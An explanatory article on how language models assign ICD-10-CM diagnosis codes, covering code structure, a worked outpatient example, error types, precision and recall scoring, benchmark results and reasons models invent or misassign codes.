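# Hallucination in Language-Model Medical Coding: ICD-10 Errors, Lookup Tools and Dedicated Models

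## What is a diagnosis code, and what counts as a hallucinated one?

Medical coding translates a patient's record into standard codes for diseases, injuries, symptoms and procedures. Hospitals and clinics put the codes on their bills, and health agencies and researchers count them. Trained specialists still do most coding by hand. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) puts the average time for one hospital inpatient at about 30 minutes.

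Researchers, hospitals and software companies now also give the task to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. "Hallucination" commonly means model output that reads well but has no basis in fact or in the text the model received. In medical coding, some authors use the word only for codes that do not exist, while others also use it for real codes that do not fit the patient.

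Most hospitals take their diagnosis codes from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which the World Health Organization maintains. Few have moved to the eleventh revision. Many countries use their own adaptation of ICD-10. The US version, ICD-10-CM (Clinical Modification), has over 70,000 diagnosis codes, and Taiwan uses it too. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026), a systematic review of 24 studies, warns that a model trained on one national version may not transfer to another.

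### How a code is built

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), two US federal bodies, issue the rules for ICD-10-CM. The current edition, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), applies from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027. Federal law requires anyone who assigns the codes to follow it.

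A code has between three and seven characters, and each further character narrows the condition. M25.561 is pain in the right knee. The M places it in chapter 13, diseases of the muscles, joints and connective tissue. (Letters and chapters do not match one to one, since infectious diseases use both A and B, and the eye and ear chapters share H.) The first three characters, M25, are the category, "other joint disorder, not elsewhere classified". M25.5 narrows this to joint pain, M25.56 to the knee, and the final 1 to the right side.

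CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, which sorts diagnosis codes into payment categories, lists only three codes for knee pain, all under M25.56: M25.561 for the right knee, M25.562 for the left, and M25.569 for when the record does not give the side. There is no code for both knees, so a coder assigns M25.561 and M25.562 together when a patient has pain in both.

M25.564 does not exist, although it looks as if it should. It has the right length and the right first five characters, and a final 4 is common in nearby codes: M25.474 is fluid in the joints of the right foot, M25.674 is stiffness of the right foot, and M79.604 is pain in the right leg. In the fluid and stiffness groups, the ankle and the foot share a fifth character, so extra final digits are needed to tell them apart. The joint pain group doesn't follow this pattern. There, M25.571 covers both the right ankle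 and the right foot, and M25.574 does not exist. Because of such irregularities, a code has to be checked against the official list to know whether it is real.

Injury codes often have seven characters, and the seventh gives the stage of care. S83.91XA is a sprain of the right knee at an initial encounter, meaning that the patient is still receiving active treatment. A final D instead means a later visit during healing. The sprain takes up only five characters, so the coder puts an X in the sixth place to keep the A in the seventh. Without the X and the A, the code is invalid. I10 (high blood pressure with no other identified cause), however, is complete at three characters because the classification does not divide it further. M25 also has three characters, but it is only a heading, and a coder may not report it.

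The list also changes every year. Norwood's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*, a summary for coding professionals, reports 190 new codes and 30 deletions for the year that began in October 2026. One deletion was Z68.1, for an adult with a body mass index of 19.9 or less. Z68.18, for an index of 18.4 or less, and Z68.19, for 18.5 to 19.9, replaced it. Z68.1 was therefore a valid code for a visit in September 2026 but not for one in December.

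### One record, step by step

Coding specialists work from three official references. The Alphabetic Index lists clinical terms, each with a candidate code. The Tabular List contains the codes in order by chapter, with notes on when each one may be used. The 121-page Official Guidelines contain the rules for choosing, combining and ordering codes. If a note in the Tabular List conflicts with the Guidelines, the coder follows the note.

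In this invented example, a 74-year-old man visits a clinic because his right knee has hurt for three weeks. The clinician finds no injury, writes "possible gout" and orders a blood test. The note also records Parkinson's disease without dyskinesia (involuntary movements), dementia due to Parkinson's disease with no behavioral or mood problems, high blood pressure and hypothyroidism. The clinician renews the medicines for all of these.

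The specialist first reads the whole note to find conditions that need a code. The knee pain, Parkinson's disease, dementia, high blood pressure and hypothyroidism all qualify. The gout does not, because coders in US outpatient care must ignore conditions that the clinician only suspects, as Motzfeldt and colleagues point out. For hospital inpatients, coders may generally report a diagnosis that is still uncertain at discharge, but HIV must be confirmed in either setting. The specialist also cannot code gout from a blood test showing high uric acid, because CMS and NCHS base a code on the provider's statement that the condition exists, whatever clinical criteria the provider used.

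The coder next looks up the condition in the Alphabetic Index. RCM Guide's *ICD 10 Codes Guide*, a manual for billing staff, describes two index paths for knee pain, "pain, knee" and "pain, joint, knee". Both lead to M25.56-, where the dash means that more characters must follow. When a record names a disease without further detail, the coder uses the default code, which for hypothyroidism is E03.9.

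Starting from the Index matters because codes for related conditions lie far apart in the classification. Motzfeldt and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which appears 39 times across several chapters. The Index lists anthrax sepsis under A22.7 and sepsis after a procedure under T81.44. Finding the right entry by reading down from the chapter headings would take a long search.

The Index alone is not enough, so the specialist checks every candidate in the Tabular List. M25.56 is divided into right, left and unspecified, and the note gives the right side, so the code is M25.561. If the clinician had left out the side, the specialist could have taken it from another clinician's entry in the record, such as a nurse's. If two entries disagreed, the specialist would have had to ask the clinician. CMS and NCHS want coders to use the unspecified-side codes only rarely, when the record doesn't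 establish the side and nobody can clarify it.

The Tabular List also has notes about which codes may appear together. An "Excludes1" note means that a coder should not use the two codes together for the same problem, and an "Excludes2" note means that the two conditions are separate and a patient may have both. RapidClaims' *M25.56 Pain in knee*, a software vendor's copy of the entry, includes both kinds of note for joint pain. A coder who has recorded knee pain can add a code for pain in a limb (M79.6-) if the patient has both, but cannot add the code for unspecified pain (R52).

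The specialist then checks the Official Guidelines, which let coders report a symptom such as pain when the clinician has not reached a firm diagnosis by the end of the visit. M25.561 is therefore correct. It would be wrong if the clinician had confirmed osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint. The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists in joint disease, advises coders to leave out right-knee pain in that case because pain is an integral part of osteoarthritis.

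Someone who knows medicine well but has not read the Guidelines would get some cases wrong. For example, when the Index links two conditions by the word "with", coders must treat them as related even if no clinician has connected them, unless the record states that they are unrelated or another rule requires a documented link.

Last, the specialist puts the codes in order, starting with the main reason for the visit, the knee pain. Parkinson's disease must come before the dementia it causes, and the Index lists the pair in that order, with the dementia code in brackets. The finished list is M25.561 (pain in right knee), G20.A1 (Parkinson's disease without dyskinesia or mention of fluctuations), F02.80 (dementia in a disease classified elsewhere, severity not specified, without behavioral or related disturbance), I10 (high blood pressure) and E03.9 (hypothyroidism, unspecified).

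The clinic sends the codes to the insurer on a claim. For a hospital stay, software uses them to help assign the diagnosis-related group, the category that sets the payment. Health agencies and researchers also use the codes for disease statistics, planning and studies.

### Four kinds of error

A non-existent code is an output that is not in the official code set for the date of the visit. A system can produce one by inventing it (M25.564), by cutting a real code short (M25.56 offered as a finished code), or by using an old list (Z68.1 for a visit in December 2026).

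An unsupported code is a real code for a condition that the record does not establish or that the rules do not allow the coder to report. For the man with the sore knee, M10.9 (gout, unspecified) would be unsupported because the clinician only suspected gout. M25.561 would also be unsupported alongside confirmed osteoarthritis, because the rules do not allow the coder to report both.

A near-miss code is a real code close to the right one but wrong in a detail such as side, severity or encounter. If the record describes pain in the right knee, M25.562 (left knee) is a near miss, and so is M25.569 (unspecified knee), since the record gives the side. These errors are easy to overlook because they can differ from the right code by a single digit.

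A missed code is one that the coder or system should have assigned but did not. If E03.9 is left off the list, neither the claim nor the statistics will include the man's hypothyroidism. Missed codes often accompany the other errors. For example, a system that writes M25.564 instead of M25.561 has also missed M25.561.

Yu's *Hybrid-Code v2*, a paper on a system that checks a language model's codes against a reference list, divides hallucinations into two types. Type I is a code that is not in the official codebook. Type II is a real code for a condition that the patient does not have. These labels differ from those in statistics, where a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a miss. Both of Yu's types are false alarms, and neither includes missed codes.

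Non-existent codes correspond exactly to Type I. Unsupported and near-miss codes mostly fall under Type II, though the fit is loose. A patient with osteoarthritis has knee pain, so M25.561 beside the osteoarthritis code is accurate but breaks the coding rules. M25.569 is also true of the man in the example, though incomplete. Neither code meets Yu's definition of Type II. But Yu also equates Type II with false positives and measures it through precision, the share of assigned codes that are correct, and both codes are errors by that measure.

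In the abstract, Yu uses "hallucination" to mean generating "invalid or unsupported codes", but the "zero hallucination" in the title covers only Type I. Roughly one in ten of the system's codes is still wrong, according to Yu's precision figures.

The narrow sense is practical because the rate of non-existent codes is easy to measure and compare between systems. Anyone with the year's code list can check whether a code exists, without medical training or access to the record, and a developer can block every code that fails the check. Checking whether a real code fits the patient is harder, because someone who knows the coding rules has to read the record, and two trained coders may still disagree.

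The broad sense is closer to the usual meaning of hallucination in language models, which covers any claim the source text does not support. It also includes errors that are harder to catch. Billing software can reject M25.564 automatically, but it would accept M10.9, which would put gout on the man's record and could affect payment or later research. A claim that a system has "no hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense its developer meant.

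### How researchers score a coding system

To score a system, researchers compare its codes with a reference answer, usually the codes that human coders assigned to the same record. Two measures do most of the work:

precision = correct codes the system assigned ÷ all codes the system assigned

recall = correct codes the system assigned ÷ all codes in the reference answer

Non-existent, unsupported and near-miss codes lower precision. Missed codes lower recall. The F1 score combines the two measures into one number, which stays close to the lower of them:

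F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a language model codes the visit above and produces G20.A1, F02.80, I10, M10.9 and M25.564.

| Reference answer | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G20.A1 | G20.A1 | correct |
| F02.80 | F02.80 | correct |
| I10 | I10 | correct |
| M25.561 | M25.564 | non-existent code, and M25.561 missed |
| E03.9 | none | missed code |
| none | M10.9 | unsupported code |

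Three of the model's five codes are correct, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The reference answer also has five codes, and the model found three of them, so recall is also 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.6. By Yu's measure, the Type I rate is one code in five, or 20%.

The F1 score would be the same if the model had written M25.562, the left knee, or a code for a broken arm instead of M25.564. F1 counts only exact matches, so a near miss lowers both precision and recall, because the wrong code is present and the correct one is missing. The order of the codes doesn't affect the score.

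Some studies report other measures, which can give very different results for the same output. The example fails on exact match, the share of records for which the whole list of codes is right, but passes on "coverage", which Yu defines as the share of records with at least one correct code. Yu calls coverage intentionally weak and advises readers to rely on recall and F1.

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 combine results over many records in different ways. Micro-F1 pools every code assignment and computes one score. Macro-F1 computes a score for each code and averages them, so a code that appears once counts as much as one that appears a thousand times. Suppose a test has only two codes. High blood pressure is correct for 90 records, and the system finds all 90 with no false alarms. Anthrax sepsis is correct for one record, and the system misses it. Micro-F1 is 0.99, while macro-F1 is the average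 of 1 and 0, which is 0.5.

Real coding resembles this example, since a few codes are very common and thousands are rare. Tangudomkit and colleagues found that macro-F1 was consistently lower than micro-F1 in the studies that reported both. A high micro-F1 reported without macro-F1 may show only that a system handles common diseases well.

Calculating any of these scores requires records whose codes are already known, and hospitals seldom release patient records. Most research therefore uses MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. Yu describes one edition, MIMIC-III, as holding over 2 million clinical notes from 53,000 intensive-care stays. Its diagnosis codes come from ICD-9-CM, the classification that US hospitals used before ICD-10-CM, so researchers must convert them before testing ICD-10 coding. By Yu's count, 24% of the ICD-9 codes in the official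 conversion tables have an exact counterpart and 73% have only an approximate one. The old code for knee pain, for example, does not give the side, so it converts to M25.569. A model that correctly reads "right knee" in the note and answers M25.561 is therefore marked wrong.

A newer edition, MIMIC-IV, includes stays that the hospital coded directly in ICD-10-CM. But one hospital's patients have a limited range of diseases. Motzfeldt and colleagues estimate that about 10% of ICD-10-CM codes occur in MIMIC, so the database cannot test a system on the other 60,000 or so.

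## How often do general language models assign wrong codes, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Published scores for general language models on medical coding run from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from the tests, because headlines use "coding" for three different tasks:

- Recall: the model receives a code's official description, such as "Pain in right knee", and has to produce M25.561.
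- Coding one condition: the model receives a clinical note, or a phrase from one, and has to code a single diagnosis.
- Coding a whole record: the model has to find every reportable condition in a patient's record and code them all, as the specialist did for the man with the sore knee.

Unless noted otherwise, the models in these tests had no code list or search tool, and nobody had trained them specially for coding.

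### Recalling a code from its description

The best-known recall test is in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), by Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues. They collected the codes that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had used over twelve months: 15,950 from ICD-10-CM, 7,697 from the older ICD-9-CM and 3,673 from CPT (Current Procedural Terminology, the US codes for billing procedures). They gave each model a code's description and asked for the code. In December 2023 they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2, all of which their developers have since replaced.

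No model got half of any list right. Soroush and colleagues give non-existent codes as a share of the wrong answers only, which for GPT-4 on ICD-10-CM was 18.5%. As a share of all answers, the figures are lower:

| Model | ICD-10-CM correct | ICD-10-CM non-existent | ICD-9-CM correct | ICD-9-CM non-existent | CPT correct | CPT non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 12% | 45.9% | 2% | 49.8% | 3% |
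| GPT-3.5 | 18.2% | 14% | 28.9% | 3% | 31.9% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 36% | 10.7% | 10% | 11.4% | 14% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 30% | 1.2% | 45% | 2.6% | 44% |

GPT-4 also gave real entries that are too broad to bill, such as category headings. Counting those raises its share of unusable ICD-10-CM answers from 12% to about 20%.

In 86% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, at least three characters in a row matched the correct code, and the errors tended to come after the third character. Mount Sinai's 2024 press release, *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential*, gives an example from ICD-9-CM in which GPT-4 was asked for the code for "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" and produced the code for "nodular prostate".

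The 33.9% score counts every code on the list equally, however rarely doctors used it. Half of the ICD-10-CM codes had appeared nine times or fewer in the year, while the most common had appeared 140,560 times. Soroush and colleagues also drew a sample of 200 codes in which common codes were more likely to be selected. GPT-4 got 75.5% of those right, though neither test involved reading a patient's note. Like macro-F1, the lower figure describes performance across the whole code list, while the higher one, like micro-F1, is closer to performance on the codes used on an ordinary day.

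In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (2026), Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea of the University of Udine repeated the exercise with eight newer models, released in 2024 and 2025, that anyone can download. They gave the models the descriptions of 12,542 codes from the World Health Organization's ICD-10. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored highest, at 31.9%. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 19.5%, the larger version of Google's medical model MedGemma scored about 7%, and most of the small models scored below 5%. Asking the models to reason step by step helped some of them, notably Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which rose from 3.1% to 17.6%, but it slightly lowered Llama's score.

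The Udine group also reversed the task by giving the models a code and asking for its description. Llama 3.1 reproduced 2,131 descriptions word for word, but for 1,189 of them it had failed to produce the code when given the description. A model that can describe a code may therefore still be unable to produce it. On ICD-11, the newest revision, the best model got 0.3% of codes right.

Lunardi and colleagues left out the commercial models, so their results do not show how well the strongest systems of 2026 would do. They also point out that recall is largely trivial for any system that can look codes up. The test is therefore relevant to systems without lookup tools.

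### Coding one condition

Several tests give the model a patient's text and ask about one diagnosis at a time. One of them, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), includes models from early 2026 but uses SNOMED CT, a detailed set of clinical terms for health records, instead of ICD-10. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 68 hospital discharge summaries with 24,087 phrases already marked, and asked for the code of each phrase.

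| Model | Correct | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% |

When the models had to find the phrases themselves, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist. The models rarely repeated an invented code many times, so a short blocklist would not have caught most of them.

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they built part of the answer key with a commercial coding engine. They acknowledge that this favors their own product, so the "correct" column may be biased. The non-existent column is more reliable because it depends only on whether a code appears in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT, though it counts retired codes and codes from the British edition as non-existent. The rates may not carry over to ICD-10-CM, because its codes are short and ordered, while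 SNOMED CT codes are long strings of digits.

A study of hand surgery in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* (August 2026) tested older models on actual ICD-10-CM codes. According to *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), a summary by HCC Buddy, a provider of coding tools, the researchers took 90 charts from three surgeons, split evenly among carpal tunnel, cubital tunnel and trigger finger releases. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini for each chart's diagnosis code and procedure code. The models got 91.5% of the procedure codes right but only 23.9% of the diagnosis codes.

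The most common diagnosis error was a wrong or missing side of the body. Carpal tunnel syndrome is G56.01 on the right, G56.02 on the left, G56.03 on both and G56.00 when the record does not give the side, so a model that recognizes the disease can still choose the wrong code. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, but a prompt that stressed the side helped. HCC Buddy gives the improvement as "40%" without making clear whether accuracy rose to 40% or by 40%.

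The 91.5% is weak evidence about procedure coding in general, since the charts covered only three common operations. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* reports that general models produced the full set of procedure codes for at most one in eight complex plastic surgery operations.

In a third test, the models also had to work out the diagnosis. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, without the section that names the main diagnosis, and asked for that diagnosis in words and its ICD-9 code. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, named a diagnosis close to the right one for 90% of patients but gave a matching code for only 45.3%. Llama 3.1 got 42.6% of the codes right,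 ChatGPT-4 40.6%, DeepSeek-R1 40.3% and Gemini 1.5 14.6%.

The same paper reports an F1 score of only 0.122 for o3 on ICD-9 coding. The authors attribute the low scores mainly to missed codes. The prompt asked for codes for the main diagnosis, but a patient's reference list could also include codes for other conditions. The 45.3% therefore seems to reflect how often o3 matched a code on the list, while the 0.122 also penalizes it for omitting codes that the prompt didn't request. Neither number measures how well o3 would code a full record.

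### Coding a whole record

*Extracting International Classification of Diseases Codes from Clinical Documentation* (Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with a human coder on 50 inpatient notes from real cases. The notes came from a collection of the American Health Information Management Association, the professional body for US coders. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 3, Google's Gemini Advanced and Meta's Llama 2.

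The human coder found 165 different codes. Every model produced more, from 221 for Gemini Advanced to 658 for Llama 2. GPT-4 had the highest agreement with the coder, at 15.2%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from -0.02 to 0.01. For the main diagnosis alone, Claude 3 did best, with 26% agreement and a kappa of 0.25.

Simmons and colleagues then looked for the causes of disagreement in a random 10% subset. With GPT-4, 60% of the discrepancies involved diagnoses that no provider had confirmed, like the suspected gout in the knee example. With Claude 2.1, 35% were hallucinations and 22% were codes for symptoms that a more specific diagnosis already explained. With GPT-3.5, 25% were codes that were too general. The subset was small, so the percentages are rough, but they show that counting only non-existent codes misses many of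 the discrepancies.

Small models that run on a clinic's own computer appeal to doctors because patient data never leaves the building. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five invented doctors' notes to five such models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4. Three of the 25 answers had the right codes. Others contained made-up codes, such as Z99.999W, and for one note DeepSeek-R1 returned only the letters I, E and A. Most of the models left the answer blank or filled in random numbers when the form had a field named "chief_complaint_code". After the researchers renamed it "diagnostic_codes", nearly every answer at least looked like a code. Five notes are too few to rank the models.

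Training on medical text did not solve the problem either. In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues at Lausanne University Hospital tested an open medical model in late 2024 on 200 fictitious emergency cases. Five doctors and nurses graded its SNOMED CT and ICD-10 codes, rating 86% of the answers highly for awareness of the context but only 2% for relevance and completeness. They judged overall quality on a five-point scale, so the 2% is not an accuracy rate like the other figures in this section.

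The largest recent test is *MedCode* (2026), a ranking by the benchmarking company Vals AI, updated on October 29, 2026. It covers 107 models and 2,755 de-identified hospital stays. The models read the discharge summary, progress notes and consultation notes, then list the main and secondary diagnoses in ICD-10-CM. Vals AI doesn't mention giving the models a lookup tool.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 63.57%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 59.06%, its newer Gemini 4 Argon 58.80%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 56.07%. The open-weight Kimi K3 from China got 49.36%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 48.49%. In an earlier post on the same benchmark, Vals AI reported scores between 49% and 53% for most leading models and a best score of 55.92%, so the top score has risen by about eight points.

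Newer versions have not always done better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.80%, almost 14 points below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT 5.1, which got 52.73%. One possible reason for Opus 5.5's lower score is that Vals AI limits each answer to 30,000 tokens (word fragments). Opus 5.5 used more than twice as many tokens per record as Opus 5, so it may sometimes have reached the limit before finishing. Vals AI doesn't report how often that happened.

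Most of the errors were missed codes. The best models did poorly even when Vals AI checked only the three-character category, so missing detail such as side or severity was not the main problem. The models did fairly well on diabetes and high blood pressure and worse on mental health conditions such as depression.

These results are nearly the reverse of those in Simmons and colleagues' study, where models listed too many codes. Better models may explain part of the difference, but so may the scoring. Vals AI does not define "accuracy" on its results page, but its breakdown into "correct", "mismatch" and "missing" suggests that it checks whether the model found each code in the answer key. Such a measure would resemble recall, and adding unsupported codes would not lower a model's score. Until Vals AI publishes the formula, 63.57% cannot be treated as a measure of how often models assign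 wrong codes.

### Is the answer key right?

Recall tests are scored against the official code list, but tests on patient records are scored against codes assigned by people, who also make mistakes.

The codes in MIMIC are those the Boston hospital assigned for billing. In 2020 Thomas Searle, Zina Ibrahim and Richard Dobson checked the codes in MIMIC-III against the discharge summaries. They concluded that the hospital had under-coded some of its most common diagnoses by up to 35%. If a model finds a diagnosis that the hospital's coder left out, the scoring program counts the correct code as a false positive, which lowers the model's precision.

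An answer key can also follow the wrong year's rules. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026), a benchmark of work that depends on long manuals, uses the hospital's codes from MIMIC-IV as its answer key. MIMIC-IV can't be filtered by the exact release of ICD-10-CM that applied to each stay, so the benchmark excludes every stay with a code that changed between the 2017 and 2019 releases.

Without such a check, a test can mark a correct answer wrong. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), which tests a system that asks clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, gives an example of a "close-but-wrong" code in which the model wrote M54.50 and the answer key had M54.5. Both codes mean low back pain, but M54.5 stopped being a complete code in October 2021, when M54.50 and two other codes replaced it. For any visit since then, only the model's code would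 be valid.

Agreement with a billing code also doesn't prove that the record supports it. HCC Buddy's *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026) describes a study in the *International Journal of Obesity* in which a language model looked for four conditions in 350 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The researchers compared its answers with the hospital's codes and then with their own reading of every summary. Judged against their own reading, the model was right 96% to 97% of the time for type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnea, and 86% of the time for high cholesterol and related disorders. The model only had to determine whether a summary mentioned a condition, which is much easier than coding. The study did not test whether the rules allowed a coder to report the condition for that stay.

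A model's score also depends on who wrote the answer key. *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Procedure Extraction in Orthopedic Surgery* compares two sets of labels for 800 operation notes, one from a surgeon and one from an administrator. Labels from 14 language models scored higher than the administrator's, by up to 10 points of macro-F1. A test that used the administrator's labels as its key would have marked many of the models' correct answers wrong. These labels were for procedures, and results for diagnoses may differ.

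Even judging whether two codes mean nearly the same thing is hard. At Mount Sinai, two physicians worked out scoring rules together and then graded how close the models' wrong codes came to the right ones. For ICD-10-CM, their kappa was 0.596, which Soroush and colleagues call moderate agreement.

Newer benchmarks are designed to have better answer keys. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) uses outpatient notes that two experts coded separately before the team resolved their disagreements. Vals AI had two certified coders follow the same process for MedCode using a professional lookup tool, but it does not report how often they initially disagreed.

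MDACE, a dataset from 2023, contains about 300 MIMIC-III hospital charts in which professional coders marked the passages that support each code. Researchers can use it to check whether a model relied on the right sentence and which codes have no support in the text. The coders' marks cover only a small part of MIMIC, so MDACE is better suited to testing models than to training them. Companies also use it in their marketing. Fierce Healthcare's *Corti releases agentic model for medical coding, says it outperforms OpenAI, Anthropic* reports that the software company Corti used MDACE to compare its own product with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

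### Lenient scoring and short code lists

Exact matching gives no credit for a near miss. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* finds that a substantial share of model errors are near misses in the code hierarchy, and argues for measures that go beyond exact match. Lunardi and colleagues in the Udine group counted the steps between the wrong code and the right one on the ICD-10 tree, where the longest possible distance is 14. The models' average errors ranged from 2.9 to 4.8 steps. This measure distinguishes small errors from large ones while still counting both as errors.

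Other lenient measures do count wrong answers as correct. A preprint from June 2026 reported 91.45% "medical accuracy" for predicting a patient's main diagnosis. HCC Buddy's *An AI hit 91% predicting ICD categories* (2026) quotes the preprint's scoring rule, under which a prediction of sepsis for a patient with a urinary tract infection "is counted as correct because both map to the Infection Related category". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, while many urinary infections clear up with a short course of antibiotics. Their ICD-10-CM codes, A41.9 and N39.0, are in different chapters.

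The revised version, *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), describes the method in more detail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues took MIMIC-IV stays with one of the ten most common main diagnoses, grouped the ten codes into seven categories, and trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal representation of each record. The classifier chooses one of the seven categories rather than writing a code, and its strict accuracy is 88.86%.

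"Medical accuracy", now 91.79%, adds credit for two pairs of related categories. For example, a prediction of heart failure due to high blood pressure counts as correct for a patient who had a heart attack. Dropping this credit would not solve the sepsis problem, because sepsis and urinary infection share a category, so confusing them doesn't lower the strict score either. Liu and colleagues present strict accuracy as their main result and describe the other as relaxed, but a reader who sees only "91%" in a headline could take it for the accuracy of ICD coding.

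Short code lists raise scores in a similar way. In 2025 Yidong Gan and colleagues reviewed US records and the research on automated coding, and made eight recommendations for bringing that research closer to coders' work. They object in particular to tests on the 50 most common codes, because hospitals use thousands. They also want researchers to build tools that assist coders, not just aim for full automation.

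Scores can fall sharply when a model has more codes to choose from. HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* describes a July 2026 preprint on a language model that works down the code hierarchy level by level. On MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, this approach scored 0.709 with 50 codes and 0.527 with all 15,761.

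## Why do language models get codes wrong?

To code a record, a model has to decide which conditions to include and then write the correct code for each, and it can fail at either step. For the man with the sore knee, M25.564 is a memory error because the model chose the right condition but wrote a code that does not exist. M10.9 is a judgment error. It is the correct code for gout, but the clinician only suspected gout.

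A wrong code does not always show which step failed. A model that answers M25.562 for a right knee may have misread the side or mixed up the last digit. Asking for the description along with the code helps distinguish the two errors. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* describes a model that coded a visit for left knee pain and wrote the correct description next to M25.561, the code for the right knee. It had read the note correctly but recalled the wrong code.

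### How a model recalls a code

A language model without a code list cannot look codes up. It reads and writes text in tokens, and at each step it calculates which token is likely to come next. A common word such as "knee" is usually a single token and appears in many sentences that give it a meaning. A code is split into several tokens. Depending on the model, M25.561 might become "M", "25", "." and "561", although the classification divides it into M25, 5, 6 and 1. The token "561" also appears in prices, page numbers and street addresses. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), a survey, concludes that splitting codes this way keeps models from recognizing the structure of a coding system.

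*MTDiag* (2026), which describes a dataset of diagnostic cases, reports that its developers used Google's MedGemma to match medical terms to identifiers in the UMLS, a US collection that links medical vocabularies. The model confidently produced identifiers that do not exist. The paper says this is because language models "encode token distributions rather than versioned database mappings".

Most codes are also rare in the text that models learn from. *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (Lee and Lindsey, 2024) points out that few clinical notes are public, and that the medical papers and abstracts developers use to teach clinical vocabulary usually leave the codes out. The Mount Sinai test showed that even in a large health system, half of the codes in use appear nine or fewer times a year.

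A model that has seen a code too rarely to reproduce it will most likely generate one that fits the pattern of neighboring codes. For example, M25.474 and M25.674 both exist, so M25.574 is a reasonable guess, but it is not a real code. Guessing this way also produces real codes with the wrong meaning, because neighboring codes often differ by one character and their descriptions share most of their wording.

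The training text also mixes codes from different years, usually without showing which year's list a code belongs to. The fiscal year 2026 update added 487 codes, revised 38 and removed 28, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CDC Posts FY 2026 ICD-10-CM Guidelines*, a notice for US nursing homes. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 new codes for the following year, 33 of them for a pregnancy that continues after the loss of a twin. A model whose training text ends before an update cannot have learned the new codes, but it was trained on years of examples of the old ones.

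Countries also use different editions of the codes, which adds to the confusion. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) explains that Taiwan adopted the 2014 edition of ICD-10-CM when it left ICD-9-CM in 2016. In that edition, G20 is a complete code for Parkinson's disease. The US list split G20 in October 2023, so G20.A1, the correct code for the man in the example, does not exist in the 2014 edition.

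### Real codes and fake ones

In January 2024, Lee and Lindsey of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how much of this structure eight models had learned. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Gemini and two medical models, Meditron and MedLlama2. The researchers gave the models codes and asked for the names. The models had no internet access.

Five of the eight models named every ICD chapter correctly. Individual codes were much harder, especially in random order, where neighboring codes gave no hint. GPT-4 did best. It fully and correctly described M80.061D as age-related osteoporosis with a fracture of the right lower leg, at a later visit, healing normally. It described T58.93XA as the initial encounter for a patient whom someone had poisoned with chlorine gas, but T58 covers carbon monoxide. GPT-4 had learned the characters for assault and initial encounter, which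 follow a pattern that repeats across the poisoning codes. It got the gas wrong because that can't be inferred from the pattern.

Lee and Lindsey then mixed in fake codes, for example by changing the last character of a real one, and told the models to name only the real codes. GPT-4 skipped 36% of the fakes, and the other models skipped none. When asked to pick out the fakes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 found 45%, and the rest found at most 27%.

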